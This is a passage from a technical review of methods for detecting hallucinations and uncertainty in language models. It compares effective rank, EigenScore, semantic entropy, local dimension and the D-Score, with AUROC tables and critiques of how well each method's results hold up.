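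The method can also use several layers from each answer, but the middle five layers, the last five and the last layer alone gave similar results. The method needs several sampled answers, because a version that measured effective rank across the layers of a single answer had an AUROC of only about 0.57.

### Semantic entropy

The main alternative to these scores is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed in *Semantic Uncertainty*. It also starts from several sampled answers, but it compares their meanings directly. A second, smaller language model checks whether the two answers in each pair imply each other, and pairs that do go into the same group. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy of the totals.

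Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94. Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33, which better reflects the model's low uncertainty about the answer.

When an OPT model with 30 billion parameters answered TriviaQA questions incorrectly, its ten sampled answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings, compared with 1.89 when it answered correctly. Counting the distinct meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was larger on CoQA, where counting gave 0.66 and semantic entropy gave 0.77.

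*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. The method's average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The paper also introduced a discrete version, which replaces the probabilities with the share of sampled answers in each group. This version performs about as well and needs only the text of the answers. However, the method can group answers incorrectly. When a model answered a question about a launch date once with "1998" and the other times with "1 October 1998", the method counted two meanings and raised a false alarm.

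### What the geometry adds

Wang and colleagues compared effective rank with both versions of semantic entropy, EigenScore and two other baselines. They used three models from 2023 and four question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four sets. "Self-check" prompts the model to judge its own answer.

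| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.678 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.747 | 0.729 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.707 |

Effective rank has the highest average for every model and the highest score in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, but the margins are tiny. On Llama-2 7B, out of every 1,000 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, it ranks about two more correctly than EigenScore and about five more than semantic entropy.

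The published averages have no confidence intervals, and other results in the same study suggest that chance could produce differences of this size. For Llama-2 13B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of effective rank was 0.741 with ten answers per question, 0.776 with fifteen and 0.744 with twenty. Wang and colleagues suggest that each task has its own best number of answers, but random variation is a simpler explanation for a rise of 0.035 and a fall of 0.032. Comparisons between methods are less noisy because all the methods score the same questions, but the results still support a tie between methods better than a win for one of them.

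Unlike semantic entropy, effective rank needs no second model to compare meanings. It took 9.5 seconds per question, almost all spent generating the answers, while semantic entropy took 11.7 seconds. However, discrete semantic entropy works without access to the hidden states that effective rank requires.

Broader comparisons don't show a consistent benefit from geometry either. *OpenHalDet* ran 16 detectors on 17 data sets and found that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable performance but does not guarantee robust gains. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) studied models that handle several media, such as text and audio, and measured the spread of answers using vectors from a separate model. Spread was a strong signal for a Gemini model, largely because it corrected for audio questions, where more agreement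 between answers went with more errors. Agreement did not have this problem for a second model, MiniCPM, and the spread measures ranked lowest among the sampling-based methods there.

Semantic entropy may also be a weak baseline outside these question sets. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for it on its own benchmark. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested effective rank against labels closer to human judgement and found that the score did not consistently track hallucinations.

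### Does effective rank count meanings?

Wang and colleagues interpret effective rank as the effective number of distinct meanings among the answers. A toy case with ten answers in two groups shows when this works. Suppose all the answers in a group have the same vector, and every vector has length 1 and coordinates that average zero. If the two groups' vectors are perpendicular, the squared singular values are the sizes of the groups. If the groups have five answers each and their vectors have cosine similarity c, the squared singular values are 5(1 + c) and 5(1 − c).

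| Ten answers | Non-zero singular values | Effective rank | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 3.16 | 1.00 | −5.99 |
| Nine and one, perpendicular | 3, 1 | 1.75 | −5.31 |
| Five and five, cosine 0.8 | 3, 1 | 1.75 | −5.31 |
| Five and five, perpendicular | 2.24, 2.24 | 2.00 | −5.20 |

Effective rank is exactly two only in the last row. A single odd answer raises it from 1 to 1.75, three quarters of the way to its value for an even split. An even split between two similar vectors also gives 1.75, so the score cannot distinguish one odd answer from real uncertainty between two close alternatives. The score would also be the same if the two groups were two phrasings of one answer, in which case semantic entropy would be zero. EigenScore is even less sensitive to the balance between the groups. The second direction adds about 0.7 to it, and evening out the groups adds only another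 0.1.

Real answers show the same problems. Wang and colleagues print the sampled answers and singular values for twelve questions. When they asked Mistral 7B for whom the temple of Vesta was built, it answered either "Vesta" or "the goddess vesta", which have the same meaning, and the effective rank was 1.71. When they asked which act of 2002 gave the citizens of certain islands full British citizenship, the model named the British Overseas Territories Act in every answer but one, where it named the British Nationality Act. Those answers have two meanings, but their effective rank was slightly lower, at 1.70. The effective rank was 2.51 for a question with five different answers about who had verbally attacked a man named Steve Stone, and 2.73 for a question with four different years as answers.

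In all twelve examples, the number of singular values clearly above zero equals the number of different wordings, if the model's main answer counts as one of the ten. This is expected because identical answers produce identical vectors, so the ordinary rank of the matrix counts wordings. Effective rank adjusts that count for how often each wording occurs and how far apart the vectors are. Meaning therefore affects it only to the extent that answers with different meanings have vectors that are farther apart.

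### Sampling temperature

Since one stray answer moves the score so much, the results depend heavily on how often the sampling produces strays. Wang and colleagues repeated their test on Mistral 7B at four temperatures, with these average AUROCs:

| Temperature | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.677 | 0.646 | 0.674 | 0.703 |
| 0.5 | 0.773 | 0.768 | 0.760 | 0.705 |
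| 1.0 | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.707 |
| 2.0 | 0.644 | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.664 |

At a sampling temperature of 0.1, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. At 2.0, its answers scatter even when it knows the fact. The self-check doesn't rely on spread in the same way, and it does best at both extremes. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked best at 0.5, where the answers were varied enough to reveal doubt but still mostly accurate. Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore's performance dropped sharply above 1.

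Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the AUROC of effective rank by about 0.1, far more than the gap between any two spread-based methods in the table. An effective rank of 2 is also stronger evidence of doubt at a low temperature than at a high one, so a threshold chosen at one temperature would not work at another.

### Errors the model repeats

Spread cannot distinguish consistently correct answers from consistently wrong ones. When asked a SQuAD question about whom a man named Frick removed from the police force, Mistral 7B answered "the corrupt" every time, but the reference answer is "anyone he suspected of being a republican". The effective rank was 1.0, the lowest possible value. It was also 1.0 when the model correctly answered "3%" every time to a question about the share of the world's population that died in the Second World War.

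Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining their method with methods that correct the model's knowledge, such as looking up documents. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say that semantic entropy does not address errors a model learned from its training data.

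Estimates of how common repeated errors are depend on the definition. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of Llama-3 8B's hallucinations on SQuAD were identical in all ten samples. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan et al., 2026) used a looser definition, requiring at least two of three wrong answers to agree. By that standard, 59 to 77% of hallucinations were repeated errors in three of the four models tested, but only 16 to 30% were in the fourth, Dream.

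*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as repeated only if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Much of that failure follows from the definition, since answers that all mean the same thing have almost no semantic entropy and can at best tie with consistent correct answers. But a score based on token probabilities also did badly, at 0.46 to 0.63, so these errors also resemble correct answers in ways the definition doesn't guarantee.

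Tan and colleagues also counted errors in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As models grew, errors that varied across sampled answers became much rarer, while repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of bigger models' mistakes, so checking spread would miss a larger share of those mistakes.

Darshan and colleagues' test was circular in the same way, because they sorted errors by how much the answers agreed and then tested disagreement as a detector of those errors. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on varying ones. The researchers then kept the groups fixed and measured spread instead by shared words and by vectors from a separate model. The gap in AUROC between the two groups shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question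 set. These measures still compare the same three answers, so some gap was likely.

A stricter test used two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which produce text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. A trained detector given only how a single answer took shape scored 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors, so a model's computation can contain some sign of them. Whether an error repeats also depends on the model. Of 347 questions that both models got wrong, 181 produced a repeated error in LLaDA and varying errors in Dream, while 17 showed the reverse pattern.

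Attempts to catch repeated errors either try to make the answers vary or look for a different signal. Chen and colleagues tried to make the answers vary with EigenScore by clipping the most extreme 0.2% of activation values at each end, because they thought these values make a model overconfident. Clipping raised the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012, but they measured it over all questions, so the gain may not come from catching repeated errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* instead trains the model to give more varied answers when it is uncertain.

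*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that small changes to a model's weights disturb a "stubborn" hallucination more than a well-supported fact, even when the model is equally confident in both. Its measure of this sensitivity was on average 2.5 times larger for stubborn hallucinations. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, associate confused hallucinations with unstable reasoning inside the model, and stubborn ones with hidden states that settle too early across the layers. They train a classifier on such geometric features and output probabilities, which requires labelled examples.

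However, hidden states may contain limited information about these errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides hallucinations into those that come from associations learned in training and those with no basis in what the model learned. The hidden states for the first kind largely overlap with those for correct answers, because the model recalls a false association in much the same way as a fact.

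A second model can help detect repeated errors, since different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a repeated error. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read each answer and trained a probe on that model's hidden states as well. On repeated errors, probes trained and tested on the same question set had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 with the original model alone, and 0.81 to 0.93 with the second model added.

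## Can a single pass over one answer reveal uncertainty or error?

Dimension scores can rank single answers better than chance, but the best-known result relies on a stored collection of other answers. That 2024 method reached an average AUROC of about 0.75 on question answering. Early scores that used only the hidden states of one text mostly had AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.6.

Researchers want a one-pass score mainly because sampling is slow. Chen and colleagues list the extra generation as a limitation of EigenScore. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) reports about 98 seconds per example for EigenScore and 2.7 seconds for its own hidden-state score, even with that score computed at all 32 layers. A one-pass score needs one run of the text through the model, or no extra run if the model has just written the answer, because the hidden states already exist. Unlike spread across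 samples, which rates the question, a one-pass score also rates the particular answer a user will see.

A score based on a single answer can't measure disagreement between answers, so it needs other data. Researchers have tried hidden states from answers to other questions, from tokens in the same text and from neighbouring layers, as well as the coordinates of a single hidden state. A one-pass score could in principle catch errors that a model repeats in every sample, because it doesn't depend on disagreement.

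### Comparing an answer with answers to other questions

Yin and colleagues estimate the local dimension around an answer by comparing its last token's hidden state at a middle layer with those of the 500 nearest answers to other questions. They treat a high dimension as a warning that the answer may be false. They reason that truthful answers resemble natural human language, which has a low dimension because it is highly structured. A false answer would mix the human distribution behind the prompt with the more complex one behind the model's invention, and the mixture would need more dimensions.

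This hypothesis requires the extra assumption that the model's correct answers are almost indistinguishable from human ones. Otherwise the mixing argument applies to correct answers too, because they also consist of model-written text after a human-written prompt.

Yin and colleagues tested the idea by giving the model the first half of a correct answer and letting it write the rest. Asked who played the title role in the Flint films, the model answered "John Cusack", but the correct answer is James Coburn. Given "James", it continued with "Garner". The estimated dimension at the last token was 4.79 for the correct answer, 5.05 for the model's own wrong answer and 6.98 for the mixed answer, "James Garner". The model's own error, the kind a detector has to catch, had a dimension only slightly higher than the correct answer's. Mixed answers usually had the highest dimension, but the test covered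 only a few examples.

A second test compared false TriviaQA answers with the reference answers to the same questions. The reference answers had a lower dimension at every position, and their dimension fell sharply towards the end. However, the neighbours in this test were complete correct answers, so a reference answer may have scored low near its end simply because it had come to resemble them.

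For Llama-2 7B, the method had an average AUROC of 0.746 over four question sets, compared with 0.694 for semantic entropy. For the 13B model, the averages were 0.764 and 0.736. These averages come from prompts without worked examples. On two of the sets, Yin and colleagues also tried prompts that began with five example questions and answers, which nearly closed the gap:

| Model and question set | Local dimension, no examples | Semantic entropy, no examples | Local dimension, five examples | Semantic entropy, five examples |
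|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.791 | 0.781 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.729 | 0.728 |
| 13B, TriviaQA | 0.775 | 0.736 | 0.793 | 0.786 |
| 13B, HotpotQA | 0.749 | 0.708 | 0.769 | 0.781 |

Local dimension's average advantage over semantic entropy fell from 0.044 to less than 0.002, mostly because semantic entropy improved. Yin and colleagues fairly describe their method as more stable, but their main comparison also shows semantic entropy where it is weakest. Local dimension would still be useful if it only matched semantic entropy, because it requires one sampled answer per question instead of ten.

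Sriramanan and colleagues object that a score requiring some 200 neighbouring samples is not really a single-response method. An operator would need to collect these samples only once if they worked for many kinds of question, so Yin and colleagues tested the method with neighbours from a different data set. The average AUROC fell only from 0.751 to 0.740. The largest drop was 0.039, for CoQA answers with neighbours from HotpotQA, and in three of the twelve combinations, neighbours from the other data set worked better than those from the same one. This suggests that an operator could reuse one collection, at least among question-answering tasks.

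The same result adds to the doubts about whether the score measures local dimension. The estimate assumes that the neighbours surround the answer on a common surface, which may not be true if they answer a different kind of question. An estimate can also be high just because a point lies far from everything else. In the earlier example with neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0, the estimated dimension was about 2.5. If the point moves 3 units away, at right angles to the surface that holds its neighbours, the distances become nearly equal, at 3.16, 3.31, 3.45 and 3.61. The estimate rises to 11.5, although the neighbours have not moved. False answers might therefore score high because they are unusual rather than because they lie on a more complex surface. Comparing the score with the plain distance to the neighbours would help to separate the two explanations.

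When Yin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to follow instructions, its average local dimension tended to rise along with its accuracy, and some temporary dips in accuracy coincided with dips in dimension. Higher dimension therefore went with better performance across versions of the model, even though it went with errors among the answers of a single version. An operator would probably have to reset an alarm threshold after an update.

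### Measuring the spread of one text's tokens

A score can avoid the collection by using the tokens of the text itself. The Hidden Score of Sriramanan and colleagues does this with the singular values of the activation matrix for the prompt and answer together:

Hidden Score = 2 × (ln σ₁ + … + ln σ_m) / m

where m is the number of tokens. The matrix is not centred, and dividing by m removes the explicit dependence on length, though not necessarily all of it. The result is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between tokens. Like EigenScore, it measures volume and not a number of directions.

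Sriramanan and colleagues tested it on passages where human annotators had marked errors, news summaries, and passages where a language model had inserted errors. They compared it with scores based on token probabilities and with an Attention Score, which is also an average log-eigenvalue but is computed from the model's attention weights. These weights determine how much each token's vector draws on the tokens before it and on itself. The table gives AUROCs with Llama-2 7B as the model reading the text.

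| Test | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Best token-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with annotated errors | 0.584 | 0.723 | 0.569 |
| Summaries by Llama-2 7B itself | 0.541 | 0.542 | 0.540 |
| Summaries by four other models | 0.572 | 0.583 | 0.546 |
| Passages with inserted errors | 0.514 | 0.696 | 0.770 |

On the annotated passages, EigenScore reached 0.590 using extra sampled responses, and the Hidden Score matched it with a small fraction of the compute. But both are too weak to be useful for flagging errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the truthful passages, the Hidden Score caught 12% of the ones with errors.

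The Attention Score's much better result isn't evidence for dimension as a diagnostic, because the score doesn't measure how hidden states spread. It averages the logs of the eigenvalues of the table of attention weights. A token can't attend to later tokens, so this table has zeros on one side of its diagonal, and its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, which are each token's attention weight on itself. The score is therefore an average of log self-attention.

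Llama-2 7B detected errors in other models' summaries slightly better than in its own. If the Hidden Score measured the writer's uncertainty, it should work better on the model's own summaries, because only the model that wrote a summary has the hidden states from writing it. The score may instead reflect how unusual the text is for the model reading it.

Results also differ by type of error. The Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.805 on invented errors, which describe things that do not exist, and 0.679 on entity errors, where a detail such as a name is wrong. It scored 0.633 on unverifiable claims, 0.587 on wrong relations and 0.563 on subjective statements. The relation test used only 50 passages, so chance could easily produce 0.587. The result for invented errors, from 120 passages, is too high to attribute to chance and is the best evidence that the tokens of a single text can reveal some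 errors.

Still, these five figures are hard to reconcile with the 0.584 for the whole data set, because their average, weighted by sample size, is about 0.66. The tests by type used separate balanced samples, and the reported layer varies between 15 and 21, so the selection of passages and layers probably explains part of the difference.

The test with inserted errors comes closest to isolating the effect of an error, because each passage has a true and a false version that differ in only a few phrases. The Hidden Score was almost at chance on this test. One reason may be that the prompts contained several reference documents, whose tokens also count towards the score. The AUROC compares false passages with true ones across all prompts, so differences between the documents could hide a small effect of the error. Comparing the two versions of each passage directly would show whether the error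 affects the score.

Among newer detectors, the D-Score of Raimondi and colleagues is based on the idea that false statements add directions of conflict. *D²HScore* (2025) combines what it calls the semantic breadth and depth of the hidden states, again without training a classifier.

### Comparing neighbouring layers

Wang and colleagues tried a one-pass version of their effective-rank method that compares layers within a single answer. In the chat version of Llama-2 7B, they computed the effective rank of the hidden states in a window of three consecutive layers, moved the window up one layer at a time, and averaged over all windows. The score could range from one to three, but it stayed around 1.9 for nearly every answer. This version's AUROC was about 0.57.

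They explain the failure by splitting the variance of a hidden state h into two parts:

Var(h) = E[Var(h | θ)] + Var(E[h | θ])

Here θ stands for the model's weights, treated as uncertain. The first term is the variation that remains when the weights are fixed, which comes from the random choice of tokens. The second measures how much the average hidden state would differ between plausible sets of weights, and represents the model's lack of knowledge. Wang and colleagues argue that training on a lot of data leaves little uncertainty about the weights, which keeps the second term small, while the variation from random token choices accumulates as the model writes. In any single answer, this sampling noise would then hide the lack of knowledge. They present both assumptions as tendencies and conclude only that the noise "may dominate".

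This account doesn't easily explain why their own method works. The method draws ten answers from one model with fixed weights, so all the spread it measures belongs to the first term, which is supposed to be noise. That spread predicts errors fairly well, so it must reflect what the model doesn't know. A model that hasn't learned a fact spreads its probability over several answers instead of putting most of it on one, as it would if it had learned the fact. Ten samples help because they give a view of this distribution that a single answer can't, and this explanation doesn't require uncertain weights.

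The choice of measure may also explain much of the failure. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so the hidden states of consecutive layers tend to be similar whatever the text. Three vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.95 between each pair have an effective rank of 1.93, close to what Wang and colleagues found. A score near 1.9 for every answer could simply reflect how the network is built. Averaging over all windows would also blur any difference that appears in only a few layers.

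Other results, including those from Tan and colleagues' probes, show that single answers contain usable information. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, model how hidden states change through the layers during generation. They report that this separates correct from incorrect answers consistently better than existing methods, including ones that draw several samples. So sampling noise can't be hiding all the information in a single answer, but the effective rank of neighbouring layers is a poor way to find what remains.

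### Counting active concepts at one token

An answer can contain one doubtful word among many safe ones, so a score for each token is useful. But a single hidden state has no spread, so a dimension-like number for one token has to count coordinates instead. *Lingtai* (Chen, 2026) does this using similarities to named concepts as the coordinates. It compares each hidden state with the model's own hidden states for the names of 161 programming concepts or 1,552 mathematical ones.

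The participation ratio of this list turned out to be useless in its raw form. It was about 160 out of 161 for programming, whether or not the model was uncertain about the next token, because every hidden state is somewhat similar to every concept. Chen therefore subtracted the average similarity and computed the ratio from the squares of what was left. If δ₁, δ₂, … are the deviations from the average, the measure is

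(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)² / (δ₁⁴ + δ₂⁴ + …)

It is close to 1 if one concept stands out and reaches 161 if all 161 deviate equally. Unlike the participation ratio of a covariance matrix, it can change for the same hidden state if the list of concepts changes.

Chen split the tokens in each problem into two halves by entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ratio was higher in the high-entropy, more uncertain half in 49 of 50 problems. On two sets of programming tasks, it was higher there in only 42% of MBPP problems and 26% of HumanEval problems. The confidence interval for the average difference included zero for MBPP but lay entirely below zero for HumanEval, so on HumanEval uncertainty was associated with fewer active concepts. Chen labels this analysis exploratory. The mathematics and programming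 results come from different models with different concept lists, so the reversal can't be attributed to the subject alone. But MBPP and HumanEval shared a model and a list, and neither showed the increase seen in mathematics.

The size of the deviations was related to uncertainty much more consistently than their number was. Their standard deviation was higher at uncertain tokens in all 50 problems of each set, for example 0.0244 compared with 0.0152 in mathematics. The participation ratio ignores overall size, so it discarded the part of the signal that held up across tasks. The concepts may not be necessary, since on HumanEval the plain variance of a hidden state's coordinates had a higher rank correlation with next-token entropy (0.38) than the variance of the concept similarities did (0.30).

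A model can be uncertain about the next token without being at risk of an error, as when it chooses among many suitable names for a variable. Chen first found that concept activity seemed to predict faulty code, but that analysis had compared tokens at different positions in the text. A second test compared failing and passing programs at matched positions, using 163 HumanEval programs written by a small coding model, 83 of which failed. The variance of the concept similarities had an AUROC of 0.619 at the end of the prompt and 0.494 at the point where a failing program first departed from the standard solution. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.642. The test did not cover the participation ratio, but it shows that a signal can track a model's token-by-token uncertainty and still be almost useless for predicting whether the result is correct.

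### Measuring before the answer begins

A score that predicted failure from the prompt could let a system switch to a slower, more careful method before writing anything. Vera proposes this use for measurements taken at the last token of the prompt, including the participation ratio. Under this proposal, a higher dimension should indicate richer preparation and better reasoning, which is the opposite of the expectation in hallucination detection.

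The first version of the study compared three prompts for the same 200 GSM8K problems, using a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. One asked for the answer directly, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked for loosely related musings without a solution. Whether step-by-step prompts raised the dimension depended on how Vera combined the layers:

| Prompt | Correct answers | Dimension, five layers pooled | Dimension, single layers |
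|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 5.5% | 2.43 | 104–110 |
| Step by step | 53% | 2.85 | 68–78 |
| Musings | – | 2.25 | 78–89 |

Step-by-step prompts had the highest dimension with the layers pooled and the lowest within single layers. Vera suggests that the high single-layer values for direct answers reflect unstructured "sprawl", while the high pooled value for step-by-step prompts reflects useful richness. This interpretation came after the results, and it would let either a high or a low dimension count as good. The pooled and single-layer values also may not use the same formula. The paper defines dimension as the number of components needed for 90% of the variance, which must be a whole number. The pooled values are not whole numbers, so they must involve another formula or an average.

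The revised version uses the participation ratio, computes it separately for each layer before averaging, and covers three models and three sets of problems. Vera reports that the main trends hold in random subsets of the problems, and that TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimate agree on the direction of the largest changes. These checks make the differences between prompts more credible, but each value still describes a set of 200 problems, so it can't predict whether the model will fail on a particular one. The first version did measure the entropy of the model's first-token prediction for each problem, which requires no labels, but its correlation with correctness was only about 0.06.

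## Does conflicting information add dimensions?

The evidence that contradictions raise the dimension of a model's hidden states is weak so far. Some researchers expect an increase because the model would have to represent both a claim and the evidence against it. The main detector built on this idea separates false passages from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.67, and studies that measure conflict more directly find increases in some layers and decreases in others.

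### The D-Score

If a passage says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the hidden states of a model that has learned it is in Paris may contain information about Rome along with traces of Paris. Raimondi and colleagues reason that these traces would point in directions that a true passage doesn't use, so the hidden states of the passage's tokens would spread more widely. They limit the hypothesis to errors that leave some sign inside the model, so it doesn't apply if the model never learned where the tower is.

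Their D-Score is a numerical rank, the number of singular values of a passage's uncentred activation matrix that are at least σ₁/τ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and τ is a tolerance greater than 1. They classify a passage as hallucinated if its D-Score exceeds a threshold.

In the argument for a higher score, the activation matrix is a sum S + C, where S comes from processing the text as it stands and C comes from the conflict. Each singular value has a direction in hidden-state space and a token pattern, which is a list of weights giving how far each token's hidden state lies along that direction. The proof assumes that C's directions and token patterns are all orthogonal to those of S, and that C's largest singular value is no larger than S's.

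1. Because of the orthogonality, one can rotate the rows and columns of the matrix so that S and C fill separate blocks. The singular values of the sum are then those of S and C pooled together.

2. The largest singular value is still σ₁ of S, so the cutoff σ₁/τ stays where it was, and every direction of S that counted before still counts.

3. If q singular values of C reach the cutoff, the D-Score rises by q.

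A small example shows how much depends on the orthogonality. Suppose τ is 4, S has singular values 10, 6 and 1, and the conflict has a single singular value of 4.

| Conflict added | Singular values of the sum | Cutoff | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 6, 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| New direction, new token pattern | 10, 6, 4, 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Leading direction, leading token pattern | 14, 6, 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
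| New direction, leading token pattern | 10.8, 6, 1 | 2.7 | 2 |

In the third row, the conflict only strengthens a direction the text already uses. This can even lower the score by raising the cutoff. For example, if the middle singular value of S were 3 instead of 6, the score would fall from 2 to 1.

In the last row, the conflict has its own direction, but every token moves along it in proportion to its position along the leading direction. The conflict therefore tilts the leading direction slightly without adding a dimension.

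A real conflict would probably fall between these cases, since it can affect only the tokens from the false claim onwards. Suppose a text has ten tokens and the leading pattern weights them equally, as it roughly would if the mean dominates the uncentred matrix. Suppose also that the conflict affects its tokens equally and doesn't overlap with the other components. If it affects the last two tokens, it contributes a singular value of about 3.5, which is large enough to count, but if it affects the last nine, it contributes only about 1.2, which is too small. So if the effect of a false claim persists, the claim could be harder to detect near the start of a text than near the end.

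### Tests on false passages

Raimondi and colleagues tested the D-Score with three models on FAVA and on summaries from RAGTruth. FAVA is a set of model-written passages in which people marked errors, and annotators checked the RAGTruth summaries against the source documents. Raimondi and colleagues also asked each model whether each FAVA passage contained a hallucination, then repeated the FAVA test without the errors that the model failed to recognize. The table gives the AUROCs.

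| Model | FAVA, all errors | FAVA, recognized errors only | RAGTruth summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.629 | 0.628 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.670 | 0.725 | 0.615 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.639 | 0.655 | 0.602 |

The D-Score beat the Hidden Score, the earlier measure of volume, by 0.03 to 0.10 in all six comparisons on the full sets. But at a threshold that flagged about 5% of truthful FAVA passages, the D-Score flagged only 13 to 18% of those with errors.

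The test on recognized errors matters most for the hypothesis, because a model that can identify an error presumably has information that conflicts with it. Raimondi and colleagues read the result for Llama-3 8B as proof that many of the detector's mistakes come from errors the model doesn't recognize, but the detector hardly improved on the other two models. Its AUROC rose by 0.055 on Llama-3, but that test had only 118 passages, which gives a standard error of about 0.05 even if the classes are equally large. The Hidden Score rose by almost as much on the same passages, from 0.571 to 0.622. The recognized errors may simply be more blatant and therefore easier for any score to detect. An operator could also find these errors by asking the model.

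The published figures use each model's best layer, chosen on the test data. For Llama-3 8B on FAVA, a broad range of neighbouring layers and tolerances gave similar results, so this choice probably explains only part of the performance. The study also didn't control for passage length, although longer passages can have higher D-Scores and have more room for errors.

It also didn't include paired true and false versions of the same passage, like those on which the Hidden Score was close to chance, so it can't isolate the effect of a conflict.

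### Sentences that stop making sense

*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025), a study of implausible sentences, has tighter controls. The researchers gave Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, 1,520 short sentences with the same grammatical structure. Half ended plausibly, as in "The baker near the school bakes bread", and half ended with a noun that made no sense, such as "sunlight". The researchers joined the hidden states of all the tokens in each sentence into one long vector, then computed the participation ratio separately for the plausible and implausible sentences at each of the 32 layers.

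The implausible sentences had a higher ratio in layers 1 to 6, by up to 1.9 dimensions at layer 5. The two groups converged at layer 12, and in deeper layers the implausible sentences had a slightly lower ratio. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that the network first spreads its activity over more directions while it integrates conflicting cues, then concentrates it as one interpretation takes over. A warning based on dimension would have to trigger on high values at layer 5 and low values at layer 20.

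The early increase may have little to do with detecting a violation. A classifier trained to separate the two groups beat chance only in layers 18 to 30, with a peak AUROC of 0.723 at layer 22. The dimension gap was largest in layers where the classifier did no better than chance, and it had reversed by layer 22. The classifier was weak because its only input was the average of all the numbers in a sentence's hidden states, and a probe with more information might have found a signal in earlier layers. But early layers mostly reflect individual words, and the paired sentences end in different nouns. If the implausible nouns were more varied than the plausible ones, they would raise the participation ratio in early layers without any conflict. Using each noun equally often in both groups would rule this out.

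Ambiguity is a milder form of conflict, in which two readings of a sentence compete. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares sentences such as "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", where either person could have given birth, with versions about "the boy of the mother", which have only one sensible reading. In six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the TwoNN estimate across sentences was generally higher for the ambiguous set, but the gap was small.

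In that study too, the sign of the difference in dimension changed with depth when the sentences compared differed in difficulty but involved no contradiction. Sentences with a clause in the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") are harder for people than equivalents with the clause at the end. The harder sentences had the higher dimension in earlier layers, but the gap closed after the middle-layer peak and reversed in four of the six models.

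### Contradicting what the model has learned

One published measure of dimensionality falls when a prompt contradicts a model's stored knowledge. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared true statements with altered ones. For example, they changed "two" to "nine" in the statement that an equation shows the equality of two expressions. They measured the last token's hidden state in the final layer. Conflict lowered what they call effective rank by about 0.03 in Qwen2.5-3B, and larger models with up to about 70 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

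Jin and colleagues use "effective rank" in yet another sense. They apply the entropy formula to the squared coordinates of a single hidden state, then divide by the number of coordinates. The result lies between 0 and 1 and measures how evenly the vector's coordinates contribute to its length. Unlike a spectral measure, it changes if the coordinate axes rotate. A fall in this value therefore doesn't contradict the D-Score hypothesis, which concerns the spread of many hidden states.

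It is also unclear whether conflict causes the fall. The paper's prompt for this task asks the model to reply only "True" or "False". The final layer's hidden state determines the next token, so the two groups could differ only because the model is about to produce different words. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a question about mangoes followed a remark about the colour of bananas. The measure was 0.672 when the remark was true and 0.668 when it was false. Replacing the remark with a single random word lowered it to 0.599, so the contradiction mattered far less than whether the prompt looked like ordinary text.

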